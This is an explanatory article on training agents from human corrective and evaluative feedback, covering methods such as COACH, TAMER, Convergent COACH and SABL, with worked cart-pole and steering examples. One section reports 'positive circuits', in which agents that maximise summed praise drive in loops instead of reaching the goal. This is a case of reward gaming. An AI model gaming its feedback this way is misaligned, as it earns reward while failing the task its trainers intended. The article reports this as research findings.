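# Reinforcement learning from corrective human feedback without an external reward function

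## Learning from corrections instead of a reward

Reinforcement learning from corrective human feedback is a family of methods for training a machine to act. A person watches the machine attempt a task and, when an action looks wrong, signals which way the action should change. The machine learns from these signals, so nobody has to write the scoring formula that ordinary reinforcement learning depends on. Most of the research is on simulated control problems and robots.

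In a standard test problem, a cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the pole falls unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. A program decides many times a second how hard to push the cart and in which direction. If the pole leans to the right and the cart follows it too weakly, a person watching presses a key that means "push harder". If the cart then overshoots, they press the key for "push less", and when the push looks about right they press nothing.

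The program is the *agent* and the watcher is the *teacher*. At each time step the agent receives a *state*, the numbers that describe the situation (here the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn), and it responds with an *action*, here a force. The function that turns states into actions is the *policy*. The central method in this field is COACH, short for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, and its original version first converts the state into a *feature vector* f: a list of numbers, one of which might be large only when the pole leans far to the right. The policy is then a weighted sum of the features,

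π(s) = fᵀθ

where θ holds one adjustable weight per feature. Learning means changing θ. A *gradient step* moves the weights a little in the direction that most reduces some measure of error, and a *learning rate* sets how far they move.

People get tired and teach in different ways, so researchers often replace them with a *simulated teacher*. This is a program that compares the agent's action with that of a reference policy that already performs well, then signals +1 if the agent should increase the action's numerical value and −1 if it should decrease it. For example, if rightward forces are positive and the agent pushes with 0.2 where the reference policy would push with 0.5, the signal is +1. The signal is also +1 if the agent pushes with −0.6 where the reference policy would use −0.4, because −0.4 is the higher number even though it is a weaker push.

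### What a reward function does, and when it is hard to supply

In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer writes a *reward function*, which produces a number after every action. For the cart it could be one point for each time step with the pole upright. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's job is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The reward carries no information about which other force would have been better, so the agent has to find that out by trying. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, describe how the REINFORCE algorithm does it: the agent plays through an episode, the algorithm computes the return that followed each action, and a gradient step then changes the probability of each action by an amount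 proportional to that return. Other algorithms first estimate a *value function*, the return to expect from each state. In all of them, every change to the policy traces back to the reward.

Rewarding an upright pole is easy. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, point to tasks where it isn't, either because the goal is vague or hard to put into a formula, or because computing the reward takes measurements that the agent has no means of making. Their own example of the measurement problem is the Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that drives along a model road using one onboard camera. For a simulated Duckiebot, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, could score the driving with the formula

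R = Cvθ − Dd

where v is the robot's speed, θ here stands for its orientation relative to the ideal path, d is its distance from that path, and C and D are constants (100 and 1). A simulator has all of these quantities to hand. On a real road somebody would have to install equipment to measure them, perhaps an overhead camera with tracking software, purely so that the robot could learn. A person standing next to the track can see that the robot is drifting left.

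The same researchers also complain that reinforcement learning needs too many trials. Their comparison algorithm, DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions), can take millions of time steps to perform well. A physical robot can't run faster than real time, and a policy that learned in a simulator often does worse outside it. These are good reasons to use human help, but they don't justify dropping the reward. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, kept a reward function and added corrections to it. Their robots learned 4 to 40 times faster than with the reward alone, depending on the task, and the reward also limited the damage from the teacher's occasional wrong corrections. Someone who already has a usable reward is probably better off using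 it. The case for corrections alone is strongest where the reward would be difficult or impossible to compute.

In their survey *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) say that a true objective exists even without a reward, but it is implicit in the teacher's mind. The learner minimises a substitute loss computed from the teacher's feedback, and the survey assumes that a policy with a low substitute loss will also do well, or nearly so, on the true objective. The method therefore depends heavily on the teacher, because if the teacher's idea of "more" and "less" leads to bad behaviour, there is no second signal to correct the policy.

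Most of the experiments still compute a reward to measure performance. In the 2018 cart-pole and car-racing experiments, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues plotted the reward their agent collected, which let them compare the agent with DDPG, but they never used the reward to update it. The fullest comparisons come from simulated tasks that already had a reward function and so least need a method without one. The evidence is thinner in the settings that motivate the work. On the real Duckiebot, the 2018 team recorded what share of the track the robot covered and compared no other method. The 2019 team also ran no comparison on a physical robot arm that pushed and reached for objects.

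### Other things a teacher could supply

"More" and "less" are *relative corrections*, which give the direction of a change but not its size. A teacher at the cart could give other kinds of information.

| Kind of feedback | What the teacher does at the cart |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Drives the cart, while the agent records the states and forces to copy later |
| Absolute correction | Supplies the force that the agent should have used in this state |
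| Relative correction | Signals "more" or "less" about the force just used |
| Evaluative feedback | Signals "good" or "bad" about the force just used |
| Preference comparison | Watches two runs and picks the better one |

Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Najar and Chetouani note that some authors use "feedback" only for evaluations, while others use it for corrections. Even so, the distinction between the two has lasted reasonably well. A 2025 survey, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, still divides feedback into signals about how to improve and signals about how well the agent is doing.

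Evaluative feedback is easier to give than corrections because the teacher only has to recognise a bad action. But it doesn't show the agent what it should have done instead, which is a bigger problem when an action has several dimensions, such as a car's steering, throttle and brake. Celemin and colleagues observe in their 2022 survey that one wrong punishment can also take many further signals to reverse, whereas a teacher who wrongly said "more" can see the effect and say "less". Corrections only work, however, when actions vary along a scale, so a teacher can call a chess move bad but can't correct it by saying "more".

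Preference comparisons require even less of the person giving feedback, who only has to choose between two runs. But a run contains hundreds of pushes, and the choice doesn't identify which ones made it better. The learning algorithm has to infer that, which requires data.

Demonstrations are at the other end. They carry a lot of information, but the teacher has to be able to do the task, and balancing a pole by hand is hard. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare a teacher who can't demonstrate to a sports coach, who usually can't match the athlete but can still help. In their motor-skills paper, Celemin and colleagues list practical obstacles to demonstrating: robots whose joints a person can't move by hand, movements too fast to guide safely, and users with a disability who have no caregiver to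 demonstrate for them. Corrections such as "more" and "less" need only a keyboard or a voice command.

Demonstrations also have a statistical problem. A skilled driver keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recordings contain few examples of a pole that leans badly. The learner makes small errors and drifts into those states, where it has little to copy. Researchers call this *covariate shift*. Corrections avoid much of it because the teacher comments on states that the learner has reached by itself. Absolute corrections, which a teacher often gives by taking over the controls, have the same advantage, but they require the teacher to know the right force. Relative corrections require only a sense of what a bit more or less force would do. But each one contains less information, so the agent may need many to settle on the right action, even in a single state.

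Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as developers apply it to language models, differs from COACH because it maximises a reward function. People compare or rank a model's outputs, and the developers fit a *reward model* that predicts those judgements. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to score highly on the reward model, which serves as the reward function even though nobody wrote it by hand. In COACH, a correction changes the policy directly. COACH also learns to predict the teacher's next signal, but it uses this prediction to decide how far each correction should move the policy, not as a quantity to maximise.

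### Reinforcement learning or imitation?

Learning from corrections may not count as reinforcement learning, because there is no reward to maximise. COACH takes the agent's last action, shifts it by a fixed amount in the direction the teacher indicates, and updates the policy towards the result. This is supervised regression, which fits a function to examples, and here the examples come from corrections. Many researchers therefore classify this work as *interactive imitation learning*, which the 2022 survey defines as the overlap between imitation learning and machine learning with a person in the loop.

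In their 2019 paper, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also liken COACH to *policy search*, a branch of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy's parameters directly, without estimating a value function. Both methods learn by changing the parameters θ, but the similarity doesn't go much further. A policy search algorithm tries variations of the policy, scores each one with a reward or cost function, and updates the parameters from the scores, while COACH has no scoring step.

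"Imitation" fits the mathematics better, although the word is slightly odd when the teacher may never have performed the task, and it can suggest that the examples are better than they are. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the closest imitation method, an expert labels each state the learner visits with the best action. A COACH label is only meant to improve on what the agent just did. If the cart pushed with 0.2 when it should have pushed with 0.5, a shift of 1 produces the label 1.2, which is in the right direction but much too large. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) addresses this mismatch with a method that treats each correction as defining a set of acceptable actions rather than an exact target.

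### Where the methods came from

Relative corrections entered robot learning through *advice-operators*. In *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2008) tested these operators on a Segway robot that had to reach a given position. The robot ran its current policy and recorded what it did. The teacher then picked a stretch of the recording and applied an operator to it, such as "accelerate", which could multiply the recorded speed by 1.1. The system derived a new policy from the edited data. The robot succeeded more often and positioned itself more accurately, and it did as well as or better than with demonstrations alone.

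Knox and Stone (2008) presented *TAMER*, a framework that lets a person train an agent through evaluative feedback, by signaling approval and disapproval while the agent acts. Later work usually cites their fuller paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009).

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar published COACH in 2015. They took the relative correction from advice-operators and had the teacher give it during the run, so that the teacher sees its effect almost at once and can correct again. They also reduced the correction to a direction. According to Najar and Chetouani, earlier systems had mainly used corrections to refine what a robot had learned from demonstrations, and COACH made correction a learning method in its own right. One early application was teaching a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to dribble a ball.

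*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) introduced a different method also called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, which learns from evaluative feedback. Both methods have neural network versions. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues' D-COACH, or Deep COACH, extends the corrective method, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the evaluative one. The 2019 paper also uses signals of −1, 0 and 1, but they mean something different. In the corrective method −1 means "decrease the action", whereas in the evaluative method it means that the action was poor, and the right remedy might well be to increase it. Here "COACH" on its own means the corrective method, and "Convergent COACH" means the 2017 method.

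## Deciding what a positive, negative or neutral signal means

A small car's steering command runs from −1 (hard right) to 1 (hard left). The car enters a left-hand bend that needs 0.5 but steers 0.2, so the teacher presses a button marked with a minus sign. The car's designer can treat that press as a number to add up, a judgment of that one action, a comparison with the car's usual steering, or a direction in which to change the command. These choices lead to different learning rules, and some can move the steering away from 0.5.

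Learners that rely on evaluative feedback usually have to vary their actions at random to discover better ones, so suppose the car varies its steering this way. It draws each command from a normal distribution with mean m = 0.1 and standard deviation σ = 0.1, and this time it drew 0.2. The learning rate α is 0.005, and F is the number the learner receives from an evaluative button.

### Adding feedback up as reward

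The simplest option is to put the person in the place of the reward function. Pilarski and colleagues (2011) trained a controller for a prosthetic arm this way, with +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval and 0 when the person did nothing. The quantity to maximise is the usual return, now F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …, and their algorithm was an *actor-critic* method, which has two parts. The critic estimates V(s), the discounted feedback still to come from state s, and after each step it computes

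δ = F + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic expected. The actor, which is the policy, then makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a normal distribution, the mean moves by αδ(a − m)/σ², where a is the action taken.

If the critic has learned nothing yet, V is 0 everywhere and the minus press gives δ = −0.5. The car's mean steering moves from 0.1 to 0.075, further from the 0.5 it needs. The policy moves lower because the teacher disapproved of 0.2, which was above the mean. More trials would eventually correct this, because the car would also try values below its mean and be punished for them. But a single press doesn't indicate which side of 0.2 to try.

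A more serious problem is that people tend to give more praise than punishment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reviewed 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, and 45 of them had given more praise than punishment in total. If a task ends when the agent reaches a goal, the praise ends too. An agent that maximises the sum of this feedback can therefore do better by going round in circles, provided that each lap earns more praise than punishment. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the value of circling is infinite. With γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step on average is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may be more than any reward the trainer gives for finishing.

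Knox and Stone called these loops *positive circuits* and tested for them with the hill-climbing car, which has to rock back and forth between two slopes to build up speed. They modelled the feedback of 19 trainers and had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise each model's output under different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, using up the 400 steps allowed without reaching the top. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, and the five agents that the researchers watched were all driving in circuits. But the trainers had taught an agent that maximised only immediate feedback, and they might have praised more carefully if they had seen their praise produce loops.

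Heavy discounting reduces the problem. Most earlier researchers had used it, with γ between 0.7 and 0.9, though Knox and Stone were the first to point out the pattern. The prosthetic arm work also discounted heavily, even with γ at 0.99, because its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead counted for only about 13% as much as immediate feedback.

Trainers also tend to praise less as the learner improves. This is sensible teaching, but an agent that adds up praise gets less for the same good behaviour, and in principle it could earn more by getting worse and then improving again. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the developers of an early chat-room agent that learned from its users' feedback had trouble with this decline.

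### Judging one action at a time

TAMER avoids praise loops by not adding feedback up at all. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already thought about an action's long-term effects before pressing the button, so the signal is a label for that action and there is no need to work out its distant consequences again. The learner fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback for each state and action. After a non-zero signal, it computes the prediction error and corrects the model by part of it. If the model is a simple table with step size η, the update is

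Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + η[F − Ĥ(s, a)]

and the agent chooses the action with the highest prediction. This amounts to setting γ to 0.

Suppose the car can choose between steering values of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, all with predictions of 0. A minus press worth −1, with η = 0.2, lowers the prediction for 0.2 to −0.2. The other two values now tie for the highest prediction, so the next time the car reaches this bend it may steer 0 or 0.5. TAMER finds good actions by elimination. Knox and Stone found that this gave their agents enough exploration without deliberate randomness, because a good trainer keeps punishing wrong actions until a better one has the highest prediction. Elimination could be slow with a steering wheel that has hundreds of positions, unless the model generalises well between neighbouring values.

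The predictions only have to rank the actions in the same order as the trainer's feedback, not match it exactly. In the first TAMER experiments, Knox and Stone had people train a Tetris player that cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, an order of magnitude faster than the best autonomous learners of the time.

It is harder to tell which action a signal refers to when several time steps pass each second, because a person can't respond to one action before the next begins. TAMER therefore spreads the signal over recent steps. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would change what the feedback means over time. They proposed using a model that can keep adapting, but they hadn't tested whether trainers' standards do rise.

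### Comparing an action with the learner's usual behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports a direct test in which participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright one avoided them but took a detour, and a good one took the shortest permitted route. After every step the participant moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward), with "do nothing" at 0.

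The dog couldn't learn. For two episodes it behaved at its announced level, and in the third it always took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that third episode, where everyone saw the same action in the same place.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad, so the dog is improving | 9.8 | 24 |
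| Alright, so the dog is steady | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good, so the dog is getting worse | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving dog got significantly more positive feedback than either of the other two, whose feedback didn't differ significantly. The paper doesn't report how many people took part. Still, the sign of the feedback changed with the dog's history, and a method that assumes a fixed score for each action can't account for that.

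The researchers' explanation is that people approximately report the *advantage* of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its current policy afterwards, and V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose. The advantage is positive if an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour, and it shrinks as the agent chooses that action more often. For example, if two actions have Q values of 10 and 4 and the agent picks each half the time, V is 7 and the better action has an advantage of 3. Once the agent picks it 90% of the time, V is 9.4 and the advantage is 0.6. The formula therefore predicts that a trainer will praise less as the learner improves.

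The steady dog fits less well with the idea that feedback reflects advantage. An action that the dog always takes has an advantage of 0, yet people punished the steady dog about as much as the one that was getting worse. They seem to have compared the action with both the dog's past behaviour and the route they wanted.

Convergent COACH takes the advantage interpretation and builds a learning rule on it. In an actor-critic method, δ is an estimate of the advantage, so if a person supplies the advantage directly, the algorithm no longer needs a critic. The person's signal goes straight into the policy update:

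Δθ = αF ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action and ∇π is the direction in which to change the weights θ to make it more probable. Dividing by π stops common actions from gaining extra weight just because the agent tries them more often.

The method depends on the teacher following this logic and grading improvement rather than correctness. In the steering case, the car usually steers 0.1 and needs 0.5, so 0.2 is an improvement and deserves a plus. With F = +1, the mean moves from 0.1 to 0.15. If the teacher presses minus because 0.2 is still wrong, the mean drops to 0.05. Later, when the car usually steers 0.4, the same 0.2 deserves a minus.

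#### What the convergence result proves

The word "convergent" refers to a mathematical result with a demanding condition, that the feedback on average equals Q(s, a) minus some quantity that doesn't depend on the action. Both the advantage and Q itself satisfy this. The learner must also visit states as often as its current policy and the discounting imply. Under these conditions, the update follows the *policy gradient*, the direction of steepest improvement in expected return. The policy then converges to a local optimum, where no small change improves it, though a much better policy may exist.

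The paper acknowledges that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy and give exact advantages. Real trainers estimate the policy by watching the learner. The theorem shows that the algorithm works with the right feedback, but experiments are needed to test whether people give that feedback. The results for the steady dog suggest that they do so only roughly.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original algorithm can settle on a poor policy if the feedback is instead the immediate reward, or a 1 for each correct action and a 0 for each wrong one. This happens because the algorithm never applies the discount factor, so it behaves as if γ were 1. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so right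 is better whenever γ is below 0.6, but the original algorithm learns to go left regardless. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that it converges for immediate rewards, correctness scores and advantages if the trainer is consistent, though the result may be a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot that isn't an optimum.

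#### Eligibility traces and the robot

A real-time version of Convergent COACH has to deal with late feedback. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and a robot may have taken many actions by then. The algorithm first matches each signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It then uses an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions' effects on the policy:

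z ← λz + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ ← θ + αFz

At each step the old trace is multiplied by a factor λ between 0 and 1, so feedback counts more for recent actions than for older ones. When λ is 0, only one action gets the credit or blame.

The team tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. A co-author trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that sent +1, −1 or +4. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's credit halved in a little under half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action taken two minutes earlier still kept about 70% of its credit, and the trainer could reward a whole sequence. Once the robot had learned to follow a pink ball, for example, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and reinforced the entire approach with a single +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

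With Convergent COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the trainer tried, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the TAMER robot to stay still near the ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it moved forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying still, so the small reward lowered that prediction below the prediction for moving forward. In Convergent COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action. These demonstrations are useful, but they involved only one trainer, an expert, so we can't tell from them how well an ordinary user would do.

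In the same paper, the researchers tested three algorithms in simulation with three kinds of feedback, running each combination 99 times. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding a row of bad cells. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates Q for every action, represented the approach of adding up feedback.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | Convergent COACH |
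| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +5 at the goal, −1 in bad cells, otherwise 0 | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| As above, plus +1 for each correct action | Fell into praise loops | Best by a small margin | Good |
| The advantage of each action | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

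Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. Convergent COACH performed best overall once it had a suitable trace. The Q-learning failure was another case of a positive circuit. A step off the best path earned 0 and the step back earned +1, an average of 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, repeating those two steps indefinitely was worth about 50, compared with 5 for finishing.

Shah and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about adding up such praise. If each correct action earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0, the best possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, and every mistake removes a term, so maximising the sum reproduces the trainer's policy. Q-learning also did well with this feedback in their grid world. But their proof assumes an infinite sum, so it doesn't cover tasks in which reaching the goal stops the praise.

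### Treating the signal as a direction

In COACH the two buttons mean "increase" and "decrease", whether or not the action was good. The target that the policy moves towards is

a + e·h

where h is +1 or −1 and e, the *error magnitude*, is the fixed size of the shift, which the designer chooses.

In the bend, the teacher presses plus, meaning "steer further left". With e = 0.2, the target is 0.4, and the policy's output moves from 0.2 towards it. This update doesn't depend on what the car usually does or which other values it has tried.

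The drawback is that a teacher who uses plus and minus to mean good and bad will send the wrong signal. If they press minus because the car is turning too little, COACH sets the target at 0 and the car turns even less. The interface therefore has to make clear what each signal means, and labels such as "more left" and "more right" are probably safer than plus and minus.

### What silence means

Teachers give no feedback most of the time, so interpreting their silence can matter as much as interpreting their button presses. A silent teacher may be satisfied, undecided, distracted or out of the room.

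TAMER skips the update when the trainer gives no signal. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer might not be paying attention, or might have stopped because the agent was already good enough. This cautious choice protects what the agent has learned, but it discards anything the trainer meant by staying quiet.

When the agent treats feedback as reward, silence counts as a reward of 0, which isn't neutral once the agent has learned to predict praise. Suppose the critic predicts V = 2 both before and after a correct action, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the trainer says nothing, the prediction error is δ = 0 + 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and the correct action becomes less likely. Simple averaging has a similar effect. An action that received +1 once and then silence four times has an average of 0.2, and it may rank below an action that the trainer praised just once by mistake.

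In Convergent COACH, a signal of 0 means that the action was about as good as usual. Silence counts as 0, so it leaves the policy unchanged, just as ignoring it would. This is correct when a trainer has stopped praising a well-learned action, because the action's advantage is then about 0. The weakness is that silence after a bad action also leaves the policy unchanged, even if the trainer was deliberately withholding praise.

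#### Inferring approval or disapproval from habits

Some trainers do withhold praise on purpose. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and respond to mistakes by doing nothing. With such a teacher silence suggests that the action was wrong, while with someone who only complains it suggests that the action was right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning). It describes a trainer with three numbers: μ⁺, the chance of staying silent after an action they think is correct; μ⁻, the chance of staying silent after one they think is wrong; and ε, the chance of misjudging the action. The probability of silence is then

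(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was correct

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if the action was wrong

A trainer who mostly praises might have μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows a correct action 14% of the time and a wrong one 86% of the time. If the agent has four possible actions and no evidence about which is correct, each starts with a 25% probability of being correct. After one silence, the probability for the action it took falls to about 5%. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, one silence raises it to about 67%. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information and the probability stays at 25%.

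An extended version, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's habits during training. Once explicit signals have shown which action is correct in some situations, the algorithm can check how often the trainer stayed silent there after correct and wrong actions, and use those rates to interpret silence in other situations.

No single interpretation of silence will suit everyone, because people give feedback in different ways. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how people trained a virtual dog to chase rats approaching from different sides of a screen. In two studies with volunteers, they classed 125 training sessions as mostly praise, 93 as explicit feedback for both correct and wrong actions, 6 as mostly punishment and 3 as mostly silence, but they had deliberately recruited dog trainers. Among paid participants from Mechanical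 Turk who trained the same dog, 85% of sessions used explicit feedback for both correct and wrong actions and only 14% used mostly praise.

The volunteers' results also show how much the interpretation matters. SABL with equal μ values, which ignores silence, learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions. A TAMER-like algorithm that ignored silence did so in 17%, and one that counted silence as a reward of 0 did so in 19%. Because SABL and the first TAMER-like algorithm both ignored silence, the gap between them must come from how they handled praise and punishment, which SABL treats as evidence about the correct action rather than as numbers to average. The second study better isolates the effect of silence. I-SABL, which learns from silence, reached a perfect policy in 50% of sessions, against 23% for SABL with equal μ values. Most participants in that study had experience training dogs,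 so the setting was favourable for an algorithm that learns from withheld praise.

An algorithm that misinterprets a trainer's silence can do worse than one that ignores it. Loftin and colleagues also ran simulated trainers in a larger grid world. With a trainer who mostly praised, SABL identified the intended policy in 65 steps on average when it had the correct μ values, and I-SABL took 69. SABL with equal values, which treats silence as uninformative, needed 153. SABL with the values for a punishing trainer failed in most runs because it interpreted the silence after each mistake as approval. The simulated trainers followed the model that the algorithms assumed, so I-SABL's advantage would probably be smaller with real people.

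I-SABL will likely have difficulty when a trainer's habits change. If a trainer praises at first and then goes quiet because the agent has learned the task, the algorithm would treat the silence as a sign of mistakes and count it against correct actions until it revised its estimate of the trainer's habits. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't allow for such changes, although about 85% of the sessions in their first volunteer study kept the same pattern from the first half to the second. Convergent COACH handles fading praise well but, unlike I-SABL, can't learn from withheld praise.

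#### Silence in COACH

Teachers in COACH don't give praise, so silence can't mean that they are withholding it. When the teacher is silent, h = 0 and the policy doesn't change. This is appropriate if the teacher is satisfied and harmless if the teacher has looked away. It is a problem only when the action was wrong and the teacher missed it or couldn't tell which way to correct it.

A teacher using a keyboard can signal neutral by pressing nothing, but a teacher's hand in front of a camera is always doing something. COACH's developers therefore gave their hand-gesture interface a neutral gesture for when no correction was needed, alongside gestures for increase, decrease, reward and punishment. They collected 1,654 images, using 60% to train the recognition software and the rest to test it. The software misclassified 9.05%, which they considered good enough for teaching. This overall error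 rate doesn't show which gestures the software confused, and some errors are worse than others. Mistaking neutral for "increase" changes an action the teacher was happy with, whereas a teacher whose "increase" is taken for neutral sees no change and can repeat the gesture.

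## Updating the policy and the feedback model from one correction

When the teacher does press a key, COACH updates both the policy and the *feedback model*, its prediction of the signal the teacher would give in each state. The size of that prediction sets how far the policy moves. A program repeats these steps for as long as the agent acts:

1. Observe the state s and compute its features f.
2. Execute the action P(s) = f·θ.
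3. Check for a correction h. If h = 0, go back to step 1.
4. Compute the prediction H(s) = f·ψ, then update the feedback model: ψ ← ψ + β(h − H(s))f.
5. Set the policy rate: α = |H(s)|.
6. Update the policy: θ ← θ + α·h·e·f.

P(s) is the action itself, unlike π(a | s) in Convergent COACH, which is a probability. Like θ, ψ holds one weight per feature. The designer chooses e and the feedback-model rate β before training starts.

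### How a correction spreads to similar states

The original COACH uses *radial basis functions* as features. Each one is large near a particular state, its centre, and fades with distance:

fᵢ(s) = exp(−½ (s − μᵢ)ᵀ Dᵢ⁻¹ (s − μᵢ))

where μᵢ is the centre and Dᵢ sets the width. For a single variable, such as the lean of the cart's pole, this is a bell curve. Suppose the centres are 10° apart and each curve has a standard deviation of 5°. When the pole is upright, the feature centred on 0° equals 1, its two neighbours equal 0.14 and the rest are almost 0.

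A correction adds a multiple of f(s) to the weights, so it changes the force in another state s′ in proportion to f(s)·f(s′). In this example, correcting the force for an upright pole changes the force at a 5° lean by two-thirds as much, at 10° by about a quarter as much and at 20° by 2% as much. The teacher therefore doesn't have to correct every angle separately. In their motor-skills paper, where the features track progress through a movement, Celemin and colleagues point out that a correction also carries over into the next few time steps, so the teacher sees its effect at once.

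The drawback is that someone has to lay out the centres by choosing a lower bound, an upper bound and a spacing for every state variable (Wout, 2019, *Policy Learning with Human Teachers*). The number of features also grows exponentially with the number of variables. With four centres per variable, the cart's four variables need 4⁴ = 256 features, and a robot with ten variables would need about a million. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) avoids the grid by using Gaussian processes, which in effect place the centres at states where the teacher has given corrections.

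### Replacing the unknown error

Suppose the cart pushes with 0.2 when it should push with 0.5. If the program knew the right force, a\*, it could update the policy by ordinary regression. The squared error is

J(θ) = ½(a\* − f·θ)²

and its gradient with respect to θ is −(a\* − f·θ)f. A step of size α against the gradient gives

θ ← θ + α(a\* − P(s))f

But the teacher has only pressed "more", which shows that the error a\* − P(s) is positive but not how large it is. COACH assumes that the error is h·e. With e = 0.4, the assumed error is 0.4 instead of the true 0.3. Substituting h·e for a\* − P(s) gives the policy update in step 6.

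The feedback model doesn't need this assumption, because the program can compare the model's prediction with the signal the teacher gave. Minimising ½(h − f·ψ)² in the same way produces the update in step 4.

*From Action Labels to Sets* calls it overoptimistic to treat a + e·h as the optimal action. For a single update, that criticism is a little harsh, because the policy doesn't jump to the target. Its output in state s changes by

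α·h·e·‖f‖²

where ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared features, about 1.04 for the upright pole above. A change in the right direction improves the action as long as it is less than twice the true error. The cart's true error is 0.3, so any increase below 0.6 helps, and one correction with e = 0.4 can't raise the force by that much. The paper itself says that the assumption becomes a critical problem when a program stores these targets and trains on them again after the policy has changed.

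A large change can overshoot when the force is already close to the right value. If the cart pushes with 0.45, for example, an increase of more than 0.1 makes the action worse. COACH therefore needs some way to take smaller steps as the policy improves.

### Using the prediction to set the step size

H(s) is roughly a running average of the teacher's signals in and around state s. Repeated "more" signals move it towards 1, repeated "less" signals move it towards −1, and alternating signals keep it near 0. COACH uses only its absolute value, so the teacher's latest signal always determines the direction of the policy change. If H(s) is 0.8 and the teacher presses "less", the force still goes down. If the teacher presses nothing, the policy doesn't change, even when the feedback model predicts a strong "more".

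Celemin and colleagues interpret alternating signals as fine-tuning. A teacher who keeps pressing "more" in the same state probably wants a force well above the current one, so large steps make sense. If "less" follows "more", the last step probably overshot the force the teacher wanted. That force then lies between the last two values, so the remaining error is smaller than the last step.

A prediction near zero can have other causes, though. The feedback model usually starts with all its weights at 0, so H(s) is also 0 in a state the teacher has never corrected. Poor features can also keep the prediction near zero. If they describe the pole's lean but not its rate of turn, a falling pole and one swinging back upright look identical to the model. The teacher may correctly say "more" for one and "less" for the other. These signals cancel, so α becomes small even though both forces may be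 far from right.

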